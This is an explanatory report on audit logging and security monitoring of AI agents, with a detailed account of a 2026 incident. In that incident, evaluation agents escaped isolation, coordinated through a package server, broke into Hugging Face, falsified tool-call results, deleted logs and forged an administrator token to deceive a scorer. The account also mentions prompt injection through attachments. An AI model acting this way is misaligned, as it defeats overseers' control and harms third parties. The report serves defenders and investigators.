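Joining the log lines is hard because mail servers and operating systems usually don't record the agent's trace ID. The SIEM has to match lines by account, computer and time, so if several copies of the agent share a computer, two runs may match the same line equally well. Ben Naim's scheme avoids part of this problem by giving each data access the ID of the event that caused it.

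Next, the SIEM groups related events into one case, so the analyst has fewer items to review. In one attack in Yang and colleagues' data, from November 2021, an attacker broke into a database server at NCSA and used it to scan other computers and guess passwords. The timeline lists 1,101 alerts. All but one concerned the compromised server, and 1,069 reported the same kind of login attempt. Grouping the alerts by server would have given the analyst one case with a count.

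For agents, grouping by run usually works better than grouping by server or account, since one account may serve hundreds of unrelated runs. But if fourteen copies of the email agent open the same attachment, grouping by run produces fourteen cases. The SIEM should also compare the triggering inputs, for example by hash, and merge cases that have the same input.

### Why the agent looks like Dana

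The mail server's log lists Dana as the sender of the zip file. When she connects the agent to her mailbox, the login service typically gives the agent a token, a string of characters that stands for her permission. The agent sends this token with each request, and the mail server checks it and logs Dana's account, so the entry is the same whether Dana or the agent sent the message.

Some services also log the application that holds the token, as in the identity line above. But if the agent works in Dana's browser, using a session she has already opened, the application and network address may both match hers. Analysts then need the agent's own record to distinguish its actions from Dana's.

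An analyst without that record could easily blame Dana and disable her account. One log shows a service account reading 212 customer records, and another shows Dana sending a file to a stranger. Together, these look like theft by an employee. Disabling her account would stop her work and the agent's emails, but the agent could still read the database through its own account.

Soto calls one version of this problem the "confused deputy", in which someone with few privileges tricks an agent with more privileges into misusing them. Customer 4471 can't access other customers' records, but the agent can, and something the customer sends could trick it into misusing that access.

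Giving the agent its own account for every service would separate its activity from Dana's, but the logs would no longer show whom it was working for. The operator needs both identities, which Mishra and Sharad's delegation gateway would supply. Ben Naim suggests a separate log event for identity, containing the service account, the outside identity linked to it, and the permissions the agent asked for and received. If the requested and granted permissions differ, the agent may have tried to go beyond its task.

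### Alert overload

These preparations matter because many SOCs already receive more alerts than they can read. NCSA's network monitor produced 115 million between April 2018 and July 2022, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day, for a team of nine. At one minute each, even 24,000 alerts would take 400 hours. (From 2020, software dealt with some of them automatically.)

Yang and colleagues could connect only 0.01% of the alerts with successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were benign triggers, where the rule had worked correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. The 21 practitioners whom Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed for *99% False Positives* similarly attributed most of their apparent false positives to benign triggers. NCSA keeps part of its network open to outside researchers, so its proportions may not hold for an ordinary company. Network alerts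 alone also could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks at NCSA in the period.

Agents will probably add many benign triggers, or alerts set off by legitimate activity, because so much of what they do would look alarming if a person did it. Better detection rules can't remove all of these alerts, since an attack and a monthly report may differ only in the task behind them. Analysts therefore need to see the agent's task alongside the alert.

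Moosmann and colleagues tested how well analysts judge and explain alarms with the context they normally have. Twelve analysts at a European SOC reviewed six real cases from their own systems, decided whether each was a true or false alarm, and explained why. They decided correctly in 83% of cases, but only 39% of the explanations gave the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would explain a case well. Participants complained of missing information even though they had all their usual tools.

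In one of the six cases, an internal computer appeared to be scanning the network, which looked like an attack. The company's asset database listed the computer as the company's own vulnerability scanner, so anyone who checked could easily resolve the case. The owner, delegator and task in an agent alert provide the same kind of context, and the analyst doesn't have to look them up.

#### Ranking the alerts

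With too many alerts to read, the order matters. Uetz and colleagues tested risk-based alerting, in which simple rules score each alert by looking at the others around it. A crashed PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but together on one computer within a day they suggest an infection. The method needs no training data, and an analyst can see why an alert scored highly. They tested five assumptions about what makes an alert riskier:

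- The detection rule has a high severity level.
- Many alerts concern the same user or computer in a short time.
- Several different rules have raised alerts about it.
- This type of alert is rare.
- The alerts don't recur at regular intervals, as those from automatic tasks often do.

A ranking's AUROC is the chance that it places a randomly chosen true alert above a randomly chosen false one. Across eight datasets, a weighted combination of all five averaged an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone and 0.5 for no ranking. The combination's AUROC also varied less between datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.09 versus 0.21 for severity alone. AUROC measures the order of the queue, not the share of alerts that are real, which stays low when attacks are rare.

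The alerts came from conventional detection tools in one company's network and four test environments, and some of the assumptions may not hold for agents. Even when agents work normally, they are often busy and behave differently from run to run, so the second, third and fourth rules could put ordinary runs at the top of the ranking. Comparing an agent's alerts with those from earlier runs of the same task might help, but the operator should test any ranking on its own past cases before relying on it.

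#### The 71% burnout figure

Articles on alert overload often report that 71% of analysts suffer from burnout. The figure comes from *Voice of the SOC Analyst* (2022), a report by Tines, which sells automation to security teams. Starting on 9 December 2021, Tines surveyed 468 full-time analysts online, all in the United States and at companies with 500 or more employees. Dark Reading's *More Than 70% of SOC Analysts Experiencing Burnout* brought the result to a wider audience.

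The 71% combines analysts who felt "very" and "somewhat" burned out. The figure is nearly five years old, so it can't show the effect of AI agents, and it doesn't show that alerts caused the burnout. When asked for their biggest daily challenge, 13.9% of the analysts chose understaffing, 10.5% manual tasks and only 7.3% too many alerts, although 36.8% included high false positive rates among their frustrations. In the same survey, 69% were very satisfied with their jobs. The next edition, Tines' *Voice of the SOC 2023* (2023), with 900 respondents, again attributed burnout to tedious and repetitive tasks.

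An operator can measure overload more directly by tracking the share of alerts in its own SOC on which nobody reaches a decision. The research survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) calls this the uninvestigated rate. If the rate rises after the company deploys agents, the team is falling behind.

### Summaries written by AI

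Half of the analysts in the 2022 Tines survey named reporting among their most time-consuming tasks, and a practitioner in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) described colleagues spending significant time on report templates and alert summaries. Language models could save some of this time and can also explain unfamiliar records. Another participant in that study, who didn't know a wireless controller's logs, found a model's explanation very helpful. Most analysts are also unfamiliar with agent traces, so similar explanations could help them.

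Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, studied how 45 analysts used language models over ten months. In 3,090 queries, the analysts mostly asked for help interpreting technical data or improving text, and they kept the decisions for themselves. That caution seems justified. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which describes an AI assistant in a working SOC, cites a study by Kramer and colleagues in which 18 analysts worked with 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the work took less effort and the summaries were more readable and consistent.

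A summary can mislead an analyst by inventing a detail or omitting one. If the summary of alert 2207 falsely claimed that Omar had approved the second email, the analyst might close the case. If it left out the blocked first attempt, the analyst would see an ordinary email with an attachment. The omission is harder to notice because the summary can still read smoothly without the missing sentence.

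Agent traces can also mislead a model that summarises them because, as Soto points out, language models have no firm boundary between instructions and data. A model summarising run r-204 has to read the attachment that may have misled the agent, and that attachment could include a line such as "describe this as a routine export".

A common remedy is to link each claim to a record. Analysts frequently need the source information to choose a response, as *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) notes in its work on evaluating SOC reports. A linked summary might read:

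```
The agent read 212 customer records [step 4]. The mail filter blocked
its first email [step 5]. Omar approved the second [no record found].
```

Software can check that each step cited in a summary exists and that the names, times and numbers match the log. But it would probably pass "The agent read 212 records to answer the customer [step 4]", which cites a real step but invents the reason for reading the records. Citations also don't show what was left out, though software can list important events that the summary doesn't cite, such as blocked calls and messages to outside addresses.

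It is safer to have ordinary code fill in the alert's factual fields from the records and have the model write only the summary line, which the analyst can ignore. *DeepFaith* (2026), which grounds incident reports in structured evidence, similarly treats language models as better suited to communicating findings than to reasoning about incidents on their own. A person's summary is an imperfect standard for judging the model's, since 61% of the explanations in Moosmann and colleagues' study were wrong or imprecise. Links to the records would help a colleague check human summaries too.

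### Normal access, wrong outcome

Suppose the operator lets the email agent issue refunds of up to $1,000, and it refunds $900 to a customer who was owed $90. The agent used its own account and a permitted tool, for the right customer, at a normal hour, so nothing about the payment would trigger a security rule. Even if an alert arrived, the SOC analyst probably wouldn't know what the customer was owed, while the manager responsible for refunds could check the amount in a minute.

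Similarly, the gym assistant had valid access to the booking system, and the gym's rules determine whether it should have removed somebody from a waiting list. Soto recommends checking whether an agent met its goal and used the right tool, as well as whether it produced errors. Alerts from these checks could go straight to the agent's owner.

The SOC can't leave these cases entirely to the business, though. Hidden instructions could produce the same $900 refund, and the refunds manager is unlikely to search the trace for them. The SOC also has people on duty at night and the means to suspend an agent. A sensible division is for the SOC to pause the agent and establish whether anyone interfered with it, while the owner decides whether the outcome was acceptable and when the agent may resume.

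This only works if the owner is reachable. If Priya is asleep when the SOC pauses the email agent, customers may wait until morning for an answer. The operator should agree in advance who decides in her absence and which functions can restart without her. The agent could resume drafting replies once the SOC has ruled out an attack, but refunds should wait because they are hard to recover.

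## Whether the record can be trusted

The analyst who pauses the email agent at night and the auditor who reads its log months later both rely on that log being trustworthy. Both need it to have three properties, and it can lack any one of them while having the other two.

| Property | Meaning | How it could fail in the email case |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every relevant action has an entry | The log leaves out the blocked first email |
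| Truth at capture | Each entry matched the event when the software wrote it | The agent sent text A, but the log shows text B |
| Integrity afterwards | Nobody has changed or removed an entry since | An administrator deletes the block after the complaint |

Most technical protections address integrity, because software can check it using the log and a little outside evidence. An auditor needs an independent source, such as a mail server's records, to check whether the log is complete and whether its entries were true when recorded. The scale of integrity strength in *Auditable Agents* does not cover either of these properties.

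### A hash chain with three records

Suppose an agent issues refunds of $90, $900 and $40 and records them in a log. The company owed the second customer only $90, and an employee wants to hide the mistake by editing the log.

A hash chain can expose the edit. It gives each record a hash, or fingerprint, that depends on the record and on the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is the nth record and H is the hash function. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but this example uses a toy function that is easier to check by hand. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the refund, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from an agreed value of 7.

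1. For the $90 refund, 31 × 7 + 90 = 307. This is less than 997, so the fingerprint is 307.
2. For the $900 refund, 31 × 307 + 900 = 10,417, which leaves a remainder of 447.
3. For the $40 refund, 31 × 447 + 40 = 13,897, which leaves a remainder of 936.

| Record | Refund | Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | 7 | 307 |
| 2 | $900 | 307 | 447 |
| 3 | $40 | 447 | 936 |

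The employee now changes $900 to $90. An auditor who recalculates record 2 gets 31 × 307 + 90 = 9,607, which leaves a remainder of 634. The log still shows 447, so the check fails.

A more careful employee would also replace 447 with 634. Record 3 would then fail, because it gives 447 as the previous fingerprint. The employee would have to correct that entry too and recalculate the last fingerprint, which becomes 751. The rewritten chain is consistent, so an auditor who has only the log would accept it. An auditor who had noted the original last fingerprint, 936, would see that it had changed. The chain therefore protects old records only if somebody outside the employee's control keeps a later fingerprint.

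Another weakness of the toy function is that a refund of $1,897 also gives record 2 the fingerprint 447, so the employee could substitute that amount without changing any fingerprints. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, and nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same one.

### Signatures and outside timestamps

With a digital signature, the recorder uses a private key to calculate a value from each record. Anyone can check the value with the matching public key, but only a holder of the private key can produce it. The employee would need that key to sign the altered records. The operator usually has the key, so signatures give little protection to a customer who suspects the operator.

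The operator can get an outside timestamp by sending the latest fingerprint to an independent service, which signs it together with the time. The service never sees the refunds. If it received 936 at 2 pm, the operator can't later claim that the chain ended in 751 at that time.

| Protection | What it detects | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Edits by someone who doesn't recalculate the rest | A full rewrite |
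| Hash chain and signatures | Rewrites by anyone without the private key | Rewrites by a key holder; deletion of the newest entries |
| Hash chain, signatures and outside timestamps | Changes to anything before the last timestamp | Changes by a key holder since then; deletion of the newest entries since then |

Deleting the newest entries is hard to detect because it leaves no gap. If the employee removes record 3, records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain with valid signatures. More frequent timestamps reduce the number of records that can be lost this way. If an agent makes 30 calls a minute and the operator obtains a timestamp every ten minutes, up to 300 calls could disappear. The service should also report when a timestamp fails to arrive on schedule, since the recorder may have stopped.

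These protections can't correct an entry that was false from the start. If the payment software reports a $900 payment to the recorder as $90, the recorder will hash, sign and timestamp the wrong amount. The bank statement would show the error. The protections also can't reveal a refund that never reached the recorder, because the chain numbers only the entries the recorder received. The Agent Audit Trail draft, which requires a hash chain, has the same limits.

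### Where to put the recorder

What a recorder misses, and whether the agent can interfere with it, depend largely on where it runs.

| Position | What it sees | What it misses | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Whatever the agent reports, including its stated reasons | Anything the agent leaves out | The whole log |
| Harness | Contexts, model outputs, tool calls and returned results | What a program does once a tool has started it | The log, if it is on the same machine |
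| Gateway | Requests that pass through it, and the replies | Local file changes and requests that take another route | Normally only the gateway's public functions |
| Operating system | Programs, files and network connections | The task, the reasoning and the content of encrypted traffic | The log, if the agent gains administrator rights |

Suppose the email agent asks its harness to run a script that prepares a refund report. The harness records the command and the reply "done". The operating system records that the script opened the customer database and connected to an outside address. If the connection bypassed the gateway, the gateway's log has no record of it. Only the harness's log shows that Dana asked for the report.

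Two recorders also let an operator estimate how many actions both missed, using a method that biologists use to count animals. If one recorder logs n₁ actions, the other logs n₂, and m actions appear in both logs, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If the harness logged 900 calls to outside services, the gateway logged 800, and 720 appear in both logs, the total is about 1,000. The harness therefore logged about 90% of the calls, and about 20 are in neither log. This estimate assumes that the harness and the gateway miss calls independently. If an agent deliberately avoids both, the true total would be higher than the estimate.

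### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to attack a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from each other and the internet. Many of the 898 tasks may be impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the tasks, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They misused Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, to exchange messages and reach the internet.

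The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to their report, about 1,200 agents were on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

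The agents had a reason to falsify their transcripts because they believed the automatic scorer would read them to check how they had obtained an answer. OpenAI's version of the test did no such check. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases it saw, they wanted to deceive the scorer rather than people.

### The missed warnings

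OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents or to recognise sooner what they had done. The first two columns below follow OpenAI's account, and the last gives a safeguard that might have helped.

| Date | What happened | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool reports scanning inside the research network. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and decide that the run need not stop | A rule that pauses the run unless staff can show that the activity is harmless |
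| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that someone has taken administrator control of Artifactory. They rebuild it, and the evaluations resume on 7 July | A review of the agents' messages before the restart |
| 8–13 July | Agents regain internet access, exchange credentials and enter Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July | Live checks of tool calls and reasoning, with power to stop a run |
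| 17 July | After Hugging Face announces a breach, OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its data is affected | A search of OpenAI's own outgoing traffic for Hugging Face |
| 19 July | The security tool reports unusual identity-related requests. Staff begin stopping the runs about five and a half hours later | A tested way to halt every run of one evaluation |

A more detailed log would probably not have changed the decision of 27 June. The responders already knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. Another team had noticed similar activity around 26 May. Yet OpenAI reports that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not see the significance of the messages. Some staff had the evidence, but it had not led to a decision to stop the tests.

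The alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a tool that monitored OpenAI's infrastructure and could detect strange traffic without analyzing the agents' task. A monitor that read the transcripts could have identified the purpose of the traffic, but at the time OpenAI mostly used such monitoring for internal coding work rather than research tests.

OpenAI didn't connect its own alert with the breach until 20 July. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored in an account at another company. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them in response to the breach. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies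 were investigating the same incident.

The match was possible because the same identifiers appeared in both companies' records. Logs shouldn't contain working passwords, but a company can store a keyed fingerprint of each credential instead. If two companies agree on the key during an investigation, they can compare fingerprints without exchanging the credentials.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

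Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without knowing about OpenAI's alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, already attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. It had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but was still checking whether the attack had affected partners or customers.

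Hugging Face's technical timeline of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, was much more specific. Willison (2026) called it extremely detailed. According to passages quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the attacker took between 9 and 13 July, or nearly three a minute for four and a half days, and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face named the volume of evidence as one of the new difficulties for defenders. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, but investigators still need records of the failures because they show what the attacker was looking for and which defences worked.

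Hugging Face rebuilt these actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox that the agent had used. Logs stored where an attacker could have changed them are weak evidence by themselves. Hugging Face could check the logs against its own servers' records, but only for actions that reached those servers. The total covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

The logs also contained little evidence of motive. Hugging Face inferred from what it could see that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR also had the agents' written reasoning, and used a model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' runs. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or earlier runs for about 30%. METR did not check the classifications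 in detail, and the two motives often overlapped. Even so, Hugging Face appears to have identified only part of what the agents wanted.

### How complete were the transcripts?

The METR team reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. OpenAI had first given the team about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the team looked for the agents that had written 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, it found only three. In a larger check, OpenAI estimated that this first set contained roughly 30% of agent activity.

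OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. This time it had searched for every ExploitGym run that mentioned the message board. METR drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the enlarged set for their origin:

- For 93, it found the exact action that had written the message.
- For another six, it identified a likely author but not the exact action.
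- For one, it found nothing.

This test is half of the two-recorder method above, because it measures how much of one record appears in another. The result of 93 in 100 has a 95% interval from about 86% to 97%. METR concludes that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the activity on the board, and that the agents in the set account for well over 95% of that activity. The test can't detect an agent that acted without using the board, because such an agent would be missing from both records.

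The larger set of records changed the findings as well as the margin of error. Only in this final stage did the METR team learn that agents had falsified some of their tool calls. An investigator who receives a selection of records should therefore run such a test before drawing conclusions from them.

When an agent's container (its isolated working environment) restarted, the transcript lost the most recent activity. METR estimates that these restarts removed 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Other transcripts ended too soon. Sending each entry to separate storage as soon as it was created would have prevented most of this loss. Agents also communicated outside the main board, including through files on other services, though METR believes that only a small minority of the messages were there.

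The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions. The team had to estimate them from the few places where a time happened to appear, such as a reply from a web server. When the team tested this method by hiding known times and estimating them from neighbouring ones, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Timestamping every action would have added almost no overhead and made it easier to establish which agent discovered something first.

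### Entries that were false from the start

METR found that agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, so that the transcript showed a different command or result from the real one. These cases were small tests of the technique and easy to spot. METR's classifier missed at least one known case, so the true share is probably somewhat higher, and METR can't rule out subtler falsification.

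A hash chain would not have helped with these entries. The agents interfered with the software that ran their commands, so the results were already false when the transcript recorded them, and a chain would have preserved them unchanged. An independent record of which programs had run, kept outside the agent's virtual machine, could have revealed that the transcript didn't match. In practice, the agents' reasoning often served as the second source, because they wrote openly about their tests. An operator can't count on this with models that, like Astra, reveal less in their reasoning.

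OpenAI observed attempts to manipulate tool records, but its report states that none affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This seems to contradict METR, which describes specific false results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI was referring only to later edits of existing entries, or if its graders and monitors read a different copy from the one METR received, but neither report settles this. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope. Because METR's evidence is more specific, an investigator should not treat the transcripts as accurate in every detail.

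### What the agents could reach

The incident involved recorders in several positions, and agents gained some access to each.

| Record | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Logs inside the agent's own container | Edited or deleted them, without affecting the transcripts that the investigators read |
| Transcripts stored elsewhere | Caused false results in some entries; METR found no successful edits afterwards |
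| Artifactory, which handled their requests for software | Gained administrator control on 26 June and again on 13 July |
| Security tool for the infrastructure | Read the credentials of its sensors on 19 July |

Keeping a second copy of the logs out of the agents' reach worked well. Several agents tried to delete evidence from the logs they could find, although most understood that a scorer would probably read a different copy.

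Artifactory's log was a poor record even before agents took over the server, because many agents shared one account and the account name in a request could not show which of them had sent it. OpenAI removed the shared account when it rebuilt the server on 5 and 6 July. Such a log would be more useful to an investigator if each run had its own identity and the log were kept on a different machine from the gateway.

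In the attack of 13 July, agents stole the private key that Artifactory used to sign access tokens and created an administrator's token with it. Artifactory accepted the token because its signature was valid. A recorder has the same weakness if its signing key is on a machine that the agent can access, so the key should be kept in separate hardware or in a service that the agent can't contact.

Some agents signed their messages. By the end of 13 July, 19 of them had published keys on the board, and METR's table lists 429 signed messages. A valid signature links a message to whoever holds the key, which helps an investigator work out who wrote it, but the message can still be wrong.

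METR saw agents try to change or delete messages on the board but found no case in which they succeeded. However, OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the system that ran it, so METR could only judge that significant changes were unlikely. If an outside service had received and timestamped fingerprints of the messages each day, METR could have checked whether those from before 19 July had changed.

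### AI agents as investigators

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. No human team could have read all the evidence in the time available. Many transcripts were several million tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person about 65,000 hours to read, or more than 30 working years.

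METR describes these analysis agents as often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents produced more than a thousand pages, and the team could check only part of them. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, a studied agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The summary did not clearly say that this was deceptive, and a later review suggested that the summary might have overstated the problem because other agents had approved the action.

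GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the model's analysis but isn't confident that it would have detected them. Having another company's model repeat part of the work would reduce the risk of undetected lies, though two models can miss the same things.

### OpenAI's new monitoring commitments

In its report, OpenAI promised to extend the monitoring of reasoning and actions to training and evaluation, with the aim of covering every task in which a model has tools. It also committed to the following:

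- The system should notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds worrying activity, and the most serious alerts should page someone at any hour.
- If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity.
- New software should let staff stop all runs of a particular evaluation or type of agent. OpenAI is also working on automatic shutdown for cases in which nobody answers a page.
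- Additional sensors on individual machines should look for signs such as an agent gaining administrator rights, and planted tripwires should reveal intruders.
- A written procedure should set out which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate and who may decide to stop a run.

The rule about pausing addresses the failure of 27 June most directly. That day, staff investigated the alert, found that a test had caused the activity, and let the run continue. Under the new rule, they would also have to show that the alert was false. How much the rule would disrupt work depends on how often the monitors are wrong, and the report gives no false alarm rate.

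OpenAI also claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating. But the company developed the monitor's coverage after studying this incident, so the claim doesn't show how well it would detect a different one. The sensors also need protection, because agents had already read the security tool's credentials.

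### The terms of access

It is reasonable to question how independent the outside review was, since OpenAI controlled much of what the investigators could examine and publish. OpenAI chose 26 June to 13 July as the review period, which excluded the message boards in May and the attack on its own infrastructure on 19 July. The investigators could request data but not collect it themselves, and they could not query the internal research model. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms. It also limited the published report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

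METR's report partly addresses whether the record can be trusted. It states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted, and it marks paraphrased reasoning and missing details. OpenAI also invited the team back twice and provided broader data when METR asked, including the transcripts that exposed the weaknesses of the first set. METR regards this as a strong precedent for future investigations.

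However, METR admits that it also worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside researchers after an incident, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It still stands by its findings. The completeness test gives some support to that confidence, because it did not depend only on OpenAI's assurance that the data was complete. No such test covers the questions that the agreement excluded, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned changes are adequate. The claim that the new monitor would have caught the agents a day earlier therefore rests on OpenAI's word.

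## What laws and official standards require

METR could read OpenAI's transcripts because OpenAI had invited it. A regulator with legal powers can read a company's records without being invited, but only if those records exist, and most companies that run agents still decide for themselves what to keep. The main official texts differ in who they are written for and whether they are binding.

| Text | Addressed to | Force in October 2026 |
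|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Companies that supply or use high-risk AI systems | Binding, but not yet applicable |
| European Commission guidelines on high-risk systems | The same companies, and the authorities that supervise them | Advisory, in draft |
| ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1, on AI system logging | Companies that supply AI systems | Voluntary |
| US memorandum M-26-14, on security logs | US federal agencies | Binding on those agencies |
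| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Organisations that use agents | Advisory |
| NIST's project on agent identity | Organisations that build or use agents | Advisory, in progress |

Of these, only the AI Act will require private companies to log what an AI system does, and it will not cover an ordinary customer service agent.

### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU AI Act imposes duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

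The European Commission's *Article 12* page has the main rule. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and the events must be relevant to three purposes. For an agent that sorts job applications, these might work as follows:

- Identifying risks and substantial modifications. The log should help someone notice that the agent has begun to reject nearly everyone from one university, or that a manager has extended it to score interviews.
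- Post-market monitoring, in which the provider follows its product after selling it. The provider might compare rejection rates before and after a model update.
- Monitoring by the deployer, which has to watch the system in use on the basis of the provider's instructions.

The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, links all three purposes to a log of inferences (the times the model produces an output). A provider can use this log to find the inputs that caused unwanted behaviour and to detect drift, a gradual change in how the system performs.

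Article 12 prescribes specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on camera. Those systems must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider must work out what to log from the article's three purposes. Article 12 therefore leaves unclear whether a recruitment agent's log must name the person who approved a rejection.

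*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight rather than to one bad output. The argument fits the third purpose well, because a deployer can hardly monitor a recruitment agent without knowing whether anyone reviews its rejections. But a company could reply that the legislators required logs to identify human verifiers only for biometric systems. No authority can enforce either reading until the article applies.

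#### How long to keep the logs

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 16(e), which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, requires providers to keep logs too. It refers to Article 19, which sets the same six-month minimum, according to the vendor Flux Point Studios. Financial institutions keep their logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

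The Act requires the system to record events throughout its lifetime, but the company does not have to keep every record that long. Suppose the agent rejects an applicant on 10 January and the company deletes logs after exactly six months, the legal minimum. If the applicant complains in August, the log will already be gone. The company may still have broken the rule, since late complaints are foreseeable in recruitment and a longer period might have been "appropriate", but the Act gives no figure beyond the minimum.

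Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control, but an agent's records are often spread across several companies. With Codex, for example, the operator can keep the encrypted part of the reasoning but cannot read it. If the model's supplier is not the provider or deployer of the high-risk system, neither duty appears to cover the supplier's readable copy.

#### From the log to an incident report

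Article 26 also requires a deployer that has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and to suspend use. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider must also report serious incidents, under Article 73.

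These deadlines start when the deployer has grounds for concern or has identified an incident, not when the harm occurs. A deployer that seldom looks at its logs may therefore report harm well after it occurs without missing a deadline, although it could be breaching its duty to monitor. Article 26 does not specify how often a deployer must check. In the Medicare case, which the Act did not cover, nearly eight weeks passed before OpenAI's staff documented the access.

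### Dates after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on why a system counts as high-risk:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and remote biometric identification.
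- 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a product under certain EU safety laws, such as a medical device, or is itself such a product.

The amendment also removes machinery from the second group. The Commission must instead add matching requirements, including those on logs and incident reports, to the machinery regulation by 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers units of the same type and model that the provider sells later. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

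This rule makes more sense for a physical product than for an agent. A vendor may replace an agent's language model, rewrite its instructions and add tools within a few months, all under the same product name. The amendment's explanation of the exemption does not address this. I would count a new language model as a significant change, because models can behave very differently in the same harness, but a vendor seeking the exemption might disagree.

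The Commission must publish guidance for providers on the post-market monitoring plan, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline.

The amendment lists "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies in a new set of technology codes. The codes describe which kinds of AI an independent assessment body is competent to examine, and they create no logging duty for agents.

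It also strengthens the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI. With some exceptions, the Office alone supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI did with Codex. If such a system is high-risk, its provider reports serious incidents to the Office. The Office can inspect premises, copy records, demand access to a system and order a company to retain data. The ordinary duty to keep logs for six months still matters, because a retention order can't recover logs the company has already deleted.

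### Which agents count as high-risk

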